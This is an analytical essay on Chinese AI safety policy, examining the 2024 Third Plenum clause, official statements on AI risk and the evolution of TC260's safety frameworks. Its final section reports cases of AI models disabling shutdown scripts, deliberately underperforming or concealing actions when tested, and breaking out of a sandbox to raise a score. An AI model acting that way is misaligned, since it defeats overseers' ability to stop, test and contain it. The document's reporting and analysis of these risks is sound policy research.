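Nobody has polled the Central Committee about AI, but in July 2024 its members approved a sentence on the subject. They adopted the plenum resolution on 18 July, and the Party published it three days later. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a guide for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found four mentions of AI among some 300 reforms. The one on safety comes near the end, in a part on national security:

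> 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度

The last column below gives the official English translation, from the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024).

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 加强……建设 | *jiaqiang … jianshe* | strengthen the building of | strengthen |
| 网络安全 | *wangluo anquan* | network safety or security | cybersecurity |
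| 体制 | *tizhi* | system, in the sense of how state bodies are organized | system |
| 建立 | *jianli* | establish, set up | institute |
| 人工智能 | *rengong zhineng* | artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence |
| 安全 | *anquan* | safety or security | safety |
| 监管 | *jianguan* | oversight, supervision or regulation | oversight |
| 制度 | *zhidu* | system or institution, usually a lasting set of rules | systems |

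The plenum clause is the second half of the sentence, from *jianli* onwards. It is twelve characters long and doesn't mention any agency or risk, so readers have had to infer both.

### What the words allow

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The noun in front of it often settles which, but the term for artificial intelligence does not. *Shipin anquan* (食品安全) is food safety, which inspectors protect by testing milk for poisons, while *liangshi anquan* (粮食安全) is food security, or having enough grain.

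Chinese officials routinely use the clause's phrase *anquan jianguan* (安全监管) for the inspection of mines, factories, food and medicines, which is meant to protect people from accidents and bad products. But the resolution also uses it for social security funds, where the official English translation has "kept safe through supervision". There the aim is to protect the money from theft and waste. Applied to AI, the phrase could likewise mean protecting people from AI systems ("safety") or protecting AI systems from hackers ("security").

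The official translators had faced the same choice one line earlier, where they translated the single term *shengwu anquan* (生物安全) as "biosafety and biosecurity", which covers both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks with germs. They could likewise have written "the safety and security of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI also points out that translations of some earlier documents used "security" where this one uses "safety". The translators therefore probably chose "safety" deliberately, but their choice is weak evidence about policy because the officials who carry out the clause will work from the Chinese.

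"Oversight" is a slightly soft translation of *jianguan*. *Jianguan* is short for *jiandu guanli* (监督管理), "supervise and manage", which is part of the Chinese names of the agencies that approve medicines and police markets. It normally implies that officials can inspect and punish businesses. The resolution also uses *jianguan zhidu*, the last four characters of the clause, in other fields. For online platforms such as shopping and delivery apps, the official English is a system of "routine regulation", which followed a harsh crackdown on those companies that ended in 2023. For factories that pollute, it is an "oversight system" built around emissions permits. The phrase could therefore describe a licensing scheme for AI models or something much milder.

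*Zhidu* is the word most likely to mislead an English reader, because the translation "institution" suggests an organization with staff. The word usually means lasting rules, such as a permit scheme. The first half of the sentence uses *tizhi*, which concerns how state bodies are organized and which of them is in charge, but the official English translates both words as "system". *Zhidu* would have been an odd choice if the drafters had mainly wanted a new AI agency, but the clause leaves room for one because rules need someone to enforce them.

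### How translators have rendered the clause

Sheehan offered his own, more direct translation a few weeks after the plenum, and the China Media Project used nearly the same words. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) has a shorter version. The main source for the word "security" is Interpret: China's partial translation of an official study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Interpret: China is a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

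| Source | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CPC Central Committee | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Several arrangements with a common purpose, and no particular degree of compulsion |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | One system, with both inspectors and binding rules |
| AI Frontiers | "AI safety supervision system" | Inspection, perhaps by a body like the British AI Safety Institute |
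| The Economist | "monitoring AI safety" | Somebody keeps watch, but may have no power to intervene |
| Interpret: China | "establish an AI security regulatory system" | Binding rules, perhaps aimed mainly at hackers or hostile states |

Sheehan's version is the closest to the Chinese, but because Chinese nouns do not show number, even he had to choose between one system and several. A single system would probably need a lead agency or a national law, while ministries could create several systems by writing rules for their own industries. The Chinese also has no equivalent of "to ensure", so AI safety is the thing to be regulated rather than a guaranteed result.

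Interpret: China's translators rendered the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the heading of the question about the clause and as "AI security" in the first line of the answer. Further down, they call the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which was about frontier AI, an "AI Security Summit". Someone who read only this version might conclude that the Party was worried about hackers, rather than the loss of control over AI that the official English might suggest.

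English sources call the document either a "resolution" or a "decision", but both names refer to the same text. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), from a website that follows China's legislature, the National People's Congress, explains that the Chinese title uses *jueding* (决定), normally translated as "decision", and that "resolution" usually translates a different word.

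### The evidence from placement

Because the clause's wording can be read in many ways, Sheehan looked at its context. The clause is in a subsection on "public security governance", which also covers emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety. He concluded that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was also confident that the clause did not concern what chatbots write, because the resolution covers generative AI in a separate section on cyberspace and public opinion.

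The verbs support him on the second point. For generative AI, the drafters promised to "improve" (完善) the mechanisms for developing and managing it, which was natural because the CAC had been regulating chatbots since 2023. In the subsection on public security, they wanted to improve, refine or strengthen what existed in every field except AI, where they wanted to "establish" a system. If they had meant the chatbot rules, they would have been promising to set up a system that already existed.

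Xi reportedly told the drafters to leave out reforms already under way, which would make "establish" even more significant, but NPC Observer found older projects in the text, including a national database of laws that the Party had first promised in a plan for 2020 to 2025. AI oversight was not a completely new idea either. The China Media Project traces it to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

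The China Media Project also described the new system as "in line with" the goal of better management of generative AI. The drafters had put these two promises in different parts of the document, and joining them makes the clause sound more like an extension of content control than it does in the original.

Sheehan's first point, about the scale of the danger, is weaker. AI is listed alongside biohazards and natural disasters, as The Economist stressed, but also alongside bad food and factory accidents, most of which hurt only a few people at a time. All these dangers injure the public, and the state expects to prevent them by inspection and to hold somebody responsible afterwards. A driverless bus that ran into a crowd would fit this list at least as well as a model that escaped its developers' control.

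The clause also shares a sentence with cybersecurity, which is mostly about stopping attackers. The drafters may have thought of AI risk as a branch of cybersecurity, or they may have been grouping tasks by department, since the CAC handles both subjects. The latter seems more likely, because the second half of the sentence would be nearly redundant if AI *anquan* were only a kind of cybersecurity. In a report issued in January 2026, CAICT treated the two as distinct. It found that AI risks are more varied than traditional network and data security risks, that they are harder to test for, and that the old methods of management fit them poorly. A think tank's report from eighteen months later can't establish what the drafters meant, but it does show that specialists close to the industry ministry distinguish between the terms.

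The clause's context gives some support to the view that "control" means the Party's control. The clause appears in a part of the resolution devoted to national security, and the next subsection covers public complaints, organized crime and neighbourhood supervision. Chinese officials would not see a sharp line between protecting the public from accidents and protecting the state from unrest.

### What officials wrote afterwards

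The best evidence for a frontier reading of the clause is an opinion article published in *People's Daily* within weeks of the plenum. According to Sheehan, it stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for both research into "frontier safety technology" and technology for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". An opinion article carries less authority than an editorial, but the Party's own newspaper printed this interpretation while officials were working out what the resolution required of them.

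Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, gave a more ordinary account on 12 August 2024, when he told Xinhua what the plenum meant for cyberspace governance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarizes his remarks on AI. He began with stronger Chinese models and computing power, then discussed the use of AI in different industries, and then turned to safety/security, where he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuse he wanted to prevent was fake information, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information.

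None of those is a catastrophe, although a plan for emergency response suggests that Zhuang was also thinking of harms more serious than copyright disputes. He placed fake information, a content problem, under safety. He was discussing the plenum's plans for cyberspace as a whole, so he may have been combining the clause on safety with the one on generative AI. But his agency writes most of the rules, so if he does not separate the two, their separation in the resolution may make little difference in practice.

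The longest explanation is in the study guide. Two publishing houses compiled it, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, to help officials understand the resolution and carry it out. The guide's answer to Question 97, on why China needs to establish the system, gives three reasons.

Their first reason is the speed of AI development. They write that large models have brought a breakthrough in general-purpose AI, and that this disruptive technology may change employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and "challenge the norms of international relations". They expect effects on economic security and social stability, but do not list weapons, hacking or loss of control among the risks. They want regulators to act before harm occurs.

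The second reason is economic. The compilers say China should learn from the human habit of "development first, governance later", a phrase that recalls the older Chinese complaint about polluting first and cleaning up later. They say it should assess the "unpredictable" risks of AI and check each disruptive innovation for loopholes and blind spots. This passage comes closest to the concerns of frontier safety researchers, because the compilers are asking regulators to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. But they want governance to accompany development, and do not suggest slowing it.

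The last reason is diplomatic. The compilers say China should help lead the global governance of AI, and they cite American safety standards, the European Union's rules and the British summit as signs that other countries take the subject seriously. They also oppose what Interpret: China translates as "walled gardens". The Chinese is *xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙), "small yard, high fence", which is how the Biden administration described its technology controls. The compilers' case for regulating AI safety therefore includes an objection to American export controls, much as McGuire would expect.

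The mention of the British summit gives more support to the other side. The compilation cites the summit as an example of the attention that countries pay to *anquan jianguan* for AI, the same phrase as in the clause. It evidently uses the phrase broadly enough to include a meeting about the risks of frontier models, though it lists none of those risks itself.

### One study guide, several impressions

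The Economist used the study guide as a clue to Xi's thinking. It quoted the advice that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", which sounds like a warning about a reckless race to build AI. The Chinese phrase behind "uninhibited growth" is *cufang zengzhang* (粗放增长), which Interpret: China translates as "extensive growth". Economists use it for growth that comes from adding more labour, land and capital rather than using them better, and Chinese leaders have been promising to move away from it for decades. The sentence does apply the idea to AI, so The Economist did not take it out of context, but a Chinese official would recognize the phrase as a familiar economic slogan.

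The same is true of the guide's most dramatic line, that AI is "tied to the destiny of all mankind". The word for destiny, *mingyun* (命运), is also in Xi's foreign policy slogan about a community with a shared future for humanity. The line introduces the section on diplomacy, and the rest of the sentence is about how all countries attach importance to regulation. The line is compatible with a fear of extinction, but an official could easily have written it without one.

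Sheehan described an official explainer that mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but no frontier risks. His description closely matches Question 97, so he was probably writing about the same text. Concordia AI highlighted the refusal to sacrifice safety and the call for prevention. All three summaries are accurate, but a reader would conclude from The Economist's that the leadership was alarmed and from Sheehan's that it was worried about jobs.

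The Economist also reported that Xi was said to have edited the guide personally, but Interpret: China credits only the teams at the two publishing houses. If Xi did not edit it, the guide records how Party publishers explained a new policy to officials, which makes it more useful for predicting how those officials will behave than for inferring what Xi thinks. The subject also seems to have been new to the compilers. In an earlier answer, they name sixteen fields that national security covers, from politics to the deep sea and the polar regions, and AI is not one of them.

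### "Big deal, imho"

In a social media thread, Sheehan first called the clause the "clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top of the Party, and that the leaders meant to act on it. He added, "Big deal, imho," a remark Bit Wise quoted. By the end of August he was more careful. He still thought the clause was significant, but wrote that it "raised as many questions as it answered" about which threats the Party meant and what it would do about them.

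The Economist made bolder claims that same month, calling the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the doomers' concerns seriously. It described the clause as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans and suggested that new restrictions on research might follow. The clause does not specify that danger, and neither it nor the study guide's answer proposes any limit on research.

One reason to be cautious about the clause on AI safety is that the resolution contains 300 reforms and covers almost every subject, and some lines are there so that the leadership can later show it had not forgotten a subject. The drafters gave up nothing by including the clause. Elsewhere in the resolution, they promised growing funds for the industries of the future and better policies to promote AI as a strategic industry, and they did not say what should happen if safety and growth conflict.

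The plenum resolution could also have been more specific by calling for an AI law. In May 2024 the State Council's annual legislative plan had listed one as "under preparation", according to Concordia AI. Two months later the resolution named seven laws that the legislature should pass or amend, on subjects including finance, private business and corruption abroad, but NPC Observer's list of the seven includes none on AI. Ng recounts that in the same month a senior official of the legislature suggested applying existing regulations flexibly and trying out local policies before any national law.

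The clause's list places AI safety beside biosafety, among subjects on which officials write rules and inspect businesses. China has national laws on food safety, medicines, workplace safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and agencies that enforce them, however unevenly. Some sceptics therefore go too far when they argue that a place on the list is worth little because the Party does not take such lists seriously.

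Sheehan was right that the clause was a big deal compared with what came before it. Unlike the 2021 ethical norms or the Global AI Governance Initiative, a plenum resolution gives instructions to the whole Chinese state. For this reason, Concordia AI expected officials to implement the clause, though it could not tell how. The clause is good evidence that the leaders wanted some sort of regulation, but much weaker evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

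### What would count as fulfilment by 2029

The resolution sets October 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, as the deadline for all its reforms. It gives no criteria for judging whether the AI oversight system exists by then, and that judgment depends on what the clause means.

Reading the clause as only about political content, or only about hacking, fits the evidence badly. If it were only about political content, the drafters would have had no reason to address generative AI in a separate line elsewhere, or to "establish" a system that already existed. The study guide would surely have mentioned hacking if the clause were only about that. A third narrow reading, that the clause is specifically about machines escaping human control, has some support in *People's Daily* and almost none in the guide.

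The clause is best read broadly, as covering serious harm to the public from AI and leaving regulators to decide which harms count. It can cover loss of control and help with biological weapons, but also fraud and unsafe vehicles. Officials can also add dangers later without changing the text, and they have begun to do so. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI, the CAC was warning about loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

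Many observers first took the clause as a hint that China would set up an AI safety institute to test frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared seven months later, may be useful in diplomacy but does not fulfil the clause. AI Frontiers calls it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and it lacked a website in Chinese, which a body meant to supervise Chinese companies would probably have.

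Risk lists and voluntary standards would not be enough either. The China Media Project treated the first version of the Framework, published that September, as an early sign of what the new system would look like, but described it as closer to a roadmap or wish list than to law. *Jianguan* means that somebody checks and can impose consequences, so a document companies are free to ignore is at most preparation for it.

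A national AI law would most clearly fulfil the clause, but the clause does not require one. Shen Chunyao, who directs the legislature's office for drafting laws, told reporters after the plenum that lawmakers could authorize trials where practical experience was still lacking, or amend several existing laws together. For most of the reforms, NPC Observer expects the legislature to pass only general provisions and leave the details to other state bodies, or to play no part at all. For AI, the CAC and a few ministries could probably fulfil the clause with a joint regulation.

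Such a regulation would have to go beyond the existing checks on chatbots. At a minimum, it would make developers test for dangers other than banned content and ordinary consumer harms, and give a named agency the power to delay or withdraw a model that failed. Ideally, it would also cover models before they reach the public, because an AI system may escape control inside the company building it. The permit scheme for polluting factories, which the resolution describes with the same words, already works this way, since a factory needs permission before it starts to discharge waste.

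The Party will judge its own performance in 2029, and the clause's wording is loose enough for it to declare success based on a few binding standards. Outsiders could apply a stricter test by asking whether any Chinese regulator has ever held back a model because of its capabilities rather than the political content it might generate.

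## What Xi Jinping and Party organs have said about AI risk

The leaders who approved the plenum clause had been talking about AI risk since at least 2018. That October, Xi told the Politburo to study and guard against the potential risks of AI, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". A *People's Daily* article quoted the same sentence in June 2026. It introduced the sentence only as something Xi had stressed, so a reader who did not recognize it could have taken it for a response to that year's models.

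Since 2023, Xi has become more specific mainly about what officials should do about AI risk, rather than about what the dangers are or how they would arise. People below him have given the more precise warnings.

### Three statements in 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Politburo held a routine meeting on the economy. According to the official account, its members called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing risks, and for a good environment for innovation. They did not name any risks. The sentence on AI directly followed one about charging stations for electric cars. The Chinese term is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and the leaders were probably thinking of ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals.

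A month later Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. Its members listed political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, as the first task and better governance of the *anquan* of networks, data and AI as the second. They also told officials to prepare for worst cases and "dangerous storms", but they meant national security as a whole, so this is weak evidence that they feared an AI catastrophe. The order of the tasks is more informative, because AI joined the security agenda alongside networks and data, directly after political security. The minister of state security used much the same order three years later.

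Xi said far more on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The English text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), begins with AI's opportunities and then turns to its "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The Chinese for "unpredictable" (难以预知) means hard to know in advance, so the phrase refers to risks that nobody can yet foresee rather than to machines that behave erratically.

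He did warn that terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs might misuse AI, and that governments might use it to spread false information and interfere in other countries' politics. He asked the major powers in particular to be careful with military AI. He also proposed a system for testing AI and grading it by risk.

Xi's line about keeping AI under human control comes in a passage asking developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, and ensure that people always stay in control. There it sounds like one of several good engineering practices. He didn't describe how people might lose control or what would follow if they did. His complaint about American restrictions dates from the same text, in which he opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries.

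### The 2025 Politburo session and the plans that followed

On 25 April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented opportunities (前所未有) and risks never encountered before (前所未遇). Zhang Xin quoted the line in an opinion article for the news site Huanqiu and listed risks that Xi had not named: biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of personal information, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical lapses and loss of control over the technology. Zhang also blamed Western technology controls for adding to the danger. Xi's wording is broad enough that an official worried about unemployment and a scientist worried about runaway AI could both cite it.

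His remedies were more concrete. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The request for emergency response systems suggests he was concerned about more than biased algorithms, but such systems could be used for a wave of deepfakes or a large cyberattack as well as for a model that had escaped control.

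However, most of the session was about growth. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi called for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and full use of China's ability to mobilize resources nationwide. Officials seem to have understood his priorities the same way. When Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, summarized Xi's teaching on AI for *Qiushi* in May 2026, he opened by describing AI as a driver of technological revolution and a strategic question for China. He did so even though he had warned a year earlier that AI could help people misuse biological and nuclear materials.

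The planning documents have a similar balance. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which set the target of 90% adoption by 2030, covers six areas of use. Cowhig (2026), a translator who blogs about Chinese politics, lists them as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Safety/security comes later, as the last of eight kinds of support for the plan. The plan mentions opaque models, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, and repeats Xi's three systems for monitoring, warning and emergencies. It does not mention loss of control or weapons.

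The Central Committee went a little further in October 2025, when its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed AI among the emerging fields in which China must strengthen its capacity to protect national security. The others were networks, data, biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea. The list does not specify which AI risks the Central Committee had in mind, but AI's status had risen, since the Party publishers' 2024 explanation of the plenum resolution did not include it among sixteen fields of national security. The listing made AI risk a standing duty for the security agencies. According to Caixin's summary of his article, Chen Yixin cited the plan's national security reforms as a reason to improve AI governance.

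### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi made risk one of the four main points of his WAIC speech on 17 July 2026. According to Zhong, the others were open development, exchange between civilizations and better global governance. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates the central passage. Xi asked his audience to "attach great importance to the various endogenous and derivative risks" of AI, and to build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He then called for a firmer safety baseline, prevention of misuse, and AI that "always remains under human control".

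Endogenous or intrinsic risks (内生风险) come from the technology itself, such as a hidden flaw in a model or decisions its makers cannot explain. Derivative risks (衍生风险) come from its use, such as companies replacing workers or people becoming dependent on chatbots. Xi gave no examples in the passage. Loss of control could reasonably belong to either group, since it might start with a model's own behaviour or with somebody giving an agent too much access.

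The experts at TC260 had already used both of these specialist terms to sort risks in the 2025 Framework, so Xi, or whoever drafted his speech, was borrowing from them. Two months after the speech, TC260 borrowed from Xi in the September 2026 Framework. Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site, quotes a sentence from it that matches his almost word for word, from the legal and monitoring systems to human control. Officials who want money or staff for this work can now cite the general secretary.

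ChinaTalk concludes that Xi raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda, but much of the passage repeated earlier statements. The monitoring, warning and emergency systems came from the 2025 Politburo session, and the words about human control came from the 2023 initiative. Xi had used the phrase eleven months before the CAC's experts described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, although a Reuters report in *The Straits Times* presents human control as a concern that reached him afterward.

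The warning was more prominent in 2026 than in 2023, when human control had been one clause in a long document. This time Xi delivered it himself, as one of four points, and Xinhua followed with a commentary on that point alone. Chinese officials look for this kind of repetition to decide which of the leader's many phrases to act on.

There is still reason to discount Xi's stronger wording, because he was speaking to an international audience in both 2023 and 2026. When he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025, he used the older, vaguer "controllable". He may have chosen the stronger wording for foreigners, though the September Framework is some evidence against this, since it is written for developers in China.

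Mint reports that right after the line on human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. This was aimed at the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also praised open-source AI in the speech and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Xi wants other governments to accept that AI is dangerous without restricting China's access to it.

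His own government has also applied the concept of national security broadly. The *People's Daily* article of June 2026 described AI as redrawing the boundaries of national security, and the five-year proposals put it on the security agencies' list. Three months after the speech, Beijing proposed export controls on Chinese AI technology, which would weaken any reply from Xi that he objects to countries protecting themselves at others' expense, not to broad definitions of security.

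### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. Its title translates as "Comprehensively build a strong AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". The table is based on the Chinese text and the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, which quotes the last item more fully.

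| Risk, in Chen's order | What he fears | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Cheap deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattacks | Models that find software flaws and carry out complex attacks, endangering critical infrastructure | States and organizations with tools like Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
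| Theft and leaks of secrets | Automated data collection, and sensitive data entered into foreign AI products | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users, and insecure agents such as OpenClaw |
| Monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed-source models | "Relevant countries", chiefly the United States |
| Social governance | Opaque or tampered systems that amplify prejudice, and automated decisions for which nobody is responsible | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
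| Warfare | Armies that use AI to find targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Rival armed forces |

Chen is far more specific than Xi. He names two American models and supports his first point by saying that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. He thinks cyberattacks have entered a stage in which finding flaws is an industry and AI is used against AI.

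In five of the six cases, people hostile to China or competing with it do much of the harm. Only the fifth is mainly about AI going wrong by itself, and there Chen worries about bias and responsibility. Catherine Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that he does not mention human extinction. A Bloomberg report in Singapore's *Business Times* calls his article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers, and concludes that he sees them mostly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry.

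Vesti.bg quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, as saying that the Party sees a race with the United States over who will control AI, information and ultimately society. Chen's remedies support the part about control, since he wants officials to uphold the Party's control of the internet and data. This partly answers Lee's question about whose control Chinese leaders have in mind.

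But Chen's job partly explains the list, and he has warned of many of the same threats in other contexts. In April 2026 he wrote an article for *Qiushi* about threats to China in general. Trivium China (2026) lists his six categories as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. He also cited the use of AI in the Iran conflict as a sign of its "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilization. By September he had made a separate list for AI, and most of its entries are versions of threats his ministry already fought.

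According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called for a platform to supervise AI security and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. Regulators could use all of these against a model that was escaping control, even if Chen wants them for other reasons. He also wants more research on chips and basic software. Like Xi, he treats security as a condition for development and never suggests slowing it.

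### The *Qiushi* article and the "intelligence explosion"

The *Qiushi* article appeared on November 16, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It warns that AI itself could develop goals at odds with what people expect and endanger the survival of humanity, whereas Chen's threats come mostly from people who use AI against China. The two concerns are compatible, and a government could assign one to its intelligence agencies and the other to its scientists. But they call for different responses, because better counter-espionage would protect China from Chen's hostile forces but not from a Chinese model with goals of its own.

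The dispute over the article begins with its central term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). Chinese speakers use *baofa* for volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of war or disease, and business journalists also use it for a boom in sales. The ordinary word for a bomb going off is *baozha* (爆炸), and 智能爆炸 would be the more literal translation of "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun described in 2021. Chinese writers have used both terms for that theory, so *baofa* could refer to it here, but it could also mean the looser "burst" that jacquesthibs mentions.

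In a burst, human researchers might still be producing the advances, and regulators could monitor their work and tell them to stop. In an explosion, AI systems would be improving themselves, perhaps too fast for anyone to intervene. Xi's early warning and emergency response systems would be quite useful in a burst, but in an explosion they would have to work before the process started.

Both translations keep the warning about human survival, so who wrote it matters more than the difference in wording. The summary of jacquesthibs's post attributes the warning to *Qiushi* and names no author, which makes its authority hard to judge. The journal carries Xi's own speeches, but in 2026 it also published articles by a minister (Chen) and the head of a think tank (Yu), and a commentary titled "Let technology always remain a human tool", which appeared on 15 July under the pen name Wen Ping. By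 Alice Miller's rule, a signed article by a scholar would represent the scholar's own view, however alarming its language. An editorial giving the journal's view would carry more authority, and an article under a leader's name would carry more still.

The Party press had printed a bolder warning ten months earlier. On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* ran a conversation between Peng Fei, a staff commentator, and Zeng Yi, the scientist who had told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In Peng and Zeng (2026), Zeng explains that the usual way of teaching a model human values, by training it on people's judgements of its answers, may well fail for a superintelligent system. He also wants an international body with real power to act. He says it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush and lead human society into irrecoverable danger.

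That conversation weakens the claim that the November article was a breakthrough. Sheehan may be right that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language, if the article speaks for the journal. But *People's Daily* is also a Central Committee publication, and Zeng asked there for a slower pace, which the *Qiushi* writer did not, though everyone knew Zeng was speaking for himself. Peng's side of the conversation is perhaps more telling. As the paper's own commentator, he asked how to keep blind competition from leading to loss of control, and accused some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor. He could take the danger seriously in print as long as he attributed the recklessness to other countries.

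The *Qiushi* article probably shows that the leadership tolerates talk of human extinction from AI. Editors at the Party's theory journal would have been unlikely to risk printing it in the week of a summit if they had expected their superiors to object. They may have been preparing officials for talks on AI with the Americans. The article is much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves believe AI could cause extinction. According to Vesti.bg, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that September's attacks on Amodei in the state media need not reflect what Chinese leaders worry about. The same caution applies to state media warnings about AI.

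The evidence would be better if Xi adopted the idea himself, as he adopted the experts' distinction between intrinsic and derivative risks. If the official account of a Politburo meeting mentioned 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") or a threat to human survival, it would no longer matter who wrote the article in *Qiushi*.

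## Which risks the official safety frameworks name

Xi's distinction between intrinsic and derivative risks came from the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a version during cybersecurity week every September since 2024. The versions have much the same structure, so readers can see which dangers the drafters added, moved or reworded as AI advanced.

### Who writes it and how they sort risks

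The national computer emergency response team organized the drafting of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei and several leading labs and universities in its acknowledgments. For version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews counts 26 organizations. With so many contributors, the Framework probably lists few risks that Chinese specialists consider absurd, but groups that large also tend to settle on vague wording.

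The 2024 framework sorts risks into inherent (or intrinsic) risks and application risks, which arise when people use AI, for example to write phishing emails. The 2025 version adds a third class, derivative risks, such as lost jobs.

Version 2.0 also introduced a method for grading risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. The method has five grades, according to OhmyNews. An AI system that runs a power grid would presumably get a higher grade than one that recommends films, even if both used the same model. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the method into a formal standard.

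### Loss of control, from a future possibility to a reported fault

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in the document** | Last of 26 risks, under "ethical risks" | A principle of governance as well as a risk | A principle, a derivative risk and a fault of existing models |
| **What AI might do** | Gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Break rules to finish a task, deceive evaluators, hide abilities or refuse instructions |
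| **Timing** | In the future | In the future, perhaps suddenly | Some models have reportedly done these things already |
| **Human survival** | No mention | Mentioned in connection with loss of control | Among the harms that call for timely action |

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists a risk of AI "attempting to seize control from humans" under a heading on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". A Reuters report carried by NDTV gives a more cautious version, in which nobody can rule out that a future AI might do these things and compete with people for control.

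The 2025 framework added a sudden leap in intelligence to its loss-of-control scenario. This makes the scenario more worrying because regulators might get no warning from earlier, weaker systems. The framework also included "trusted application, preventing loss of control" among its governing principles.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) made a bigger change by placing behaviour closely related to loss of control near the start of its list of inherent risks, though loss of control itself is still a derivative risk. The fourth fault it lists for AI models, after hallucination, unreliable safeguards and vulnerability to attack, is "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). A model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorization to complete a task, or deceive the people testing it and hide what it can do.

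A box beneath this entry describes three cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and altered or disabled the script that would have shut them down. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In the third case, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real systems outside. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, although TC260 names neither company. TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests are valid.

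The 2024 text describes an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power, much like the machine that Gao Wen and his colleagues feared in 2021. In the 2026 text, the model is only trying to finish a task or get a good score, and it gets round whatever stands in its way. Readers who think machine consciousness is a fantasy can still take this danger seriously. The section on cyberattacks follows the same logic, describing an agent that pursues a legitimate goal, decides on its own to attack, and might cause a large incident without warning.

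The drafters did not say which models had misbehaved. CAICT's January 2026 report gives examples, almost all of them American, including a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. So the change in the Framework need not mean that Chinese regulators had found such behaviour in Chinese models. It does show that TC260 accepts foreign evidence and did not share the view of Huawei's Eric Xu that China should experience these risks before dealing with them.

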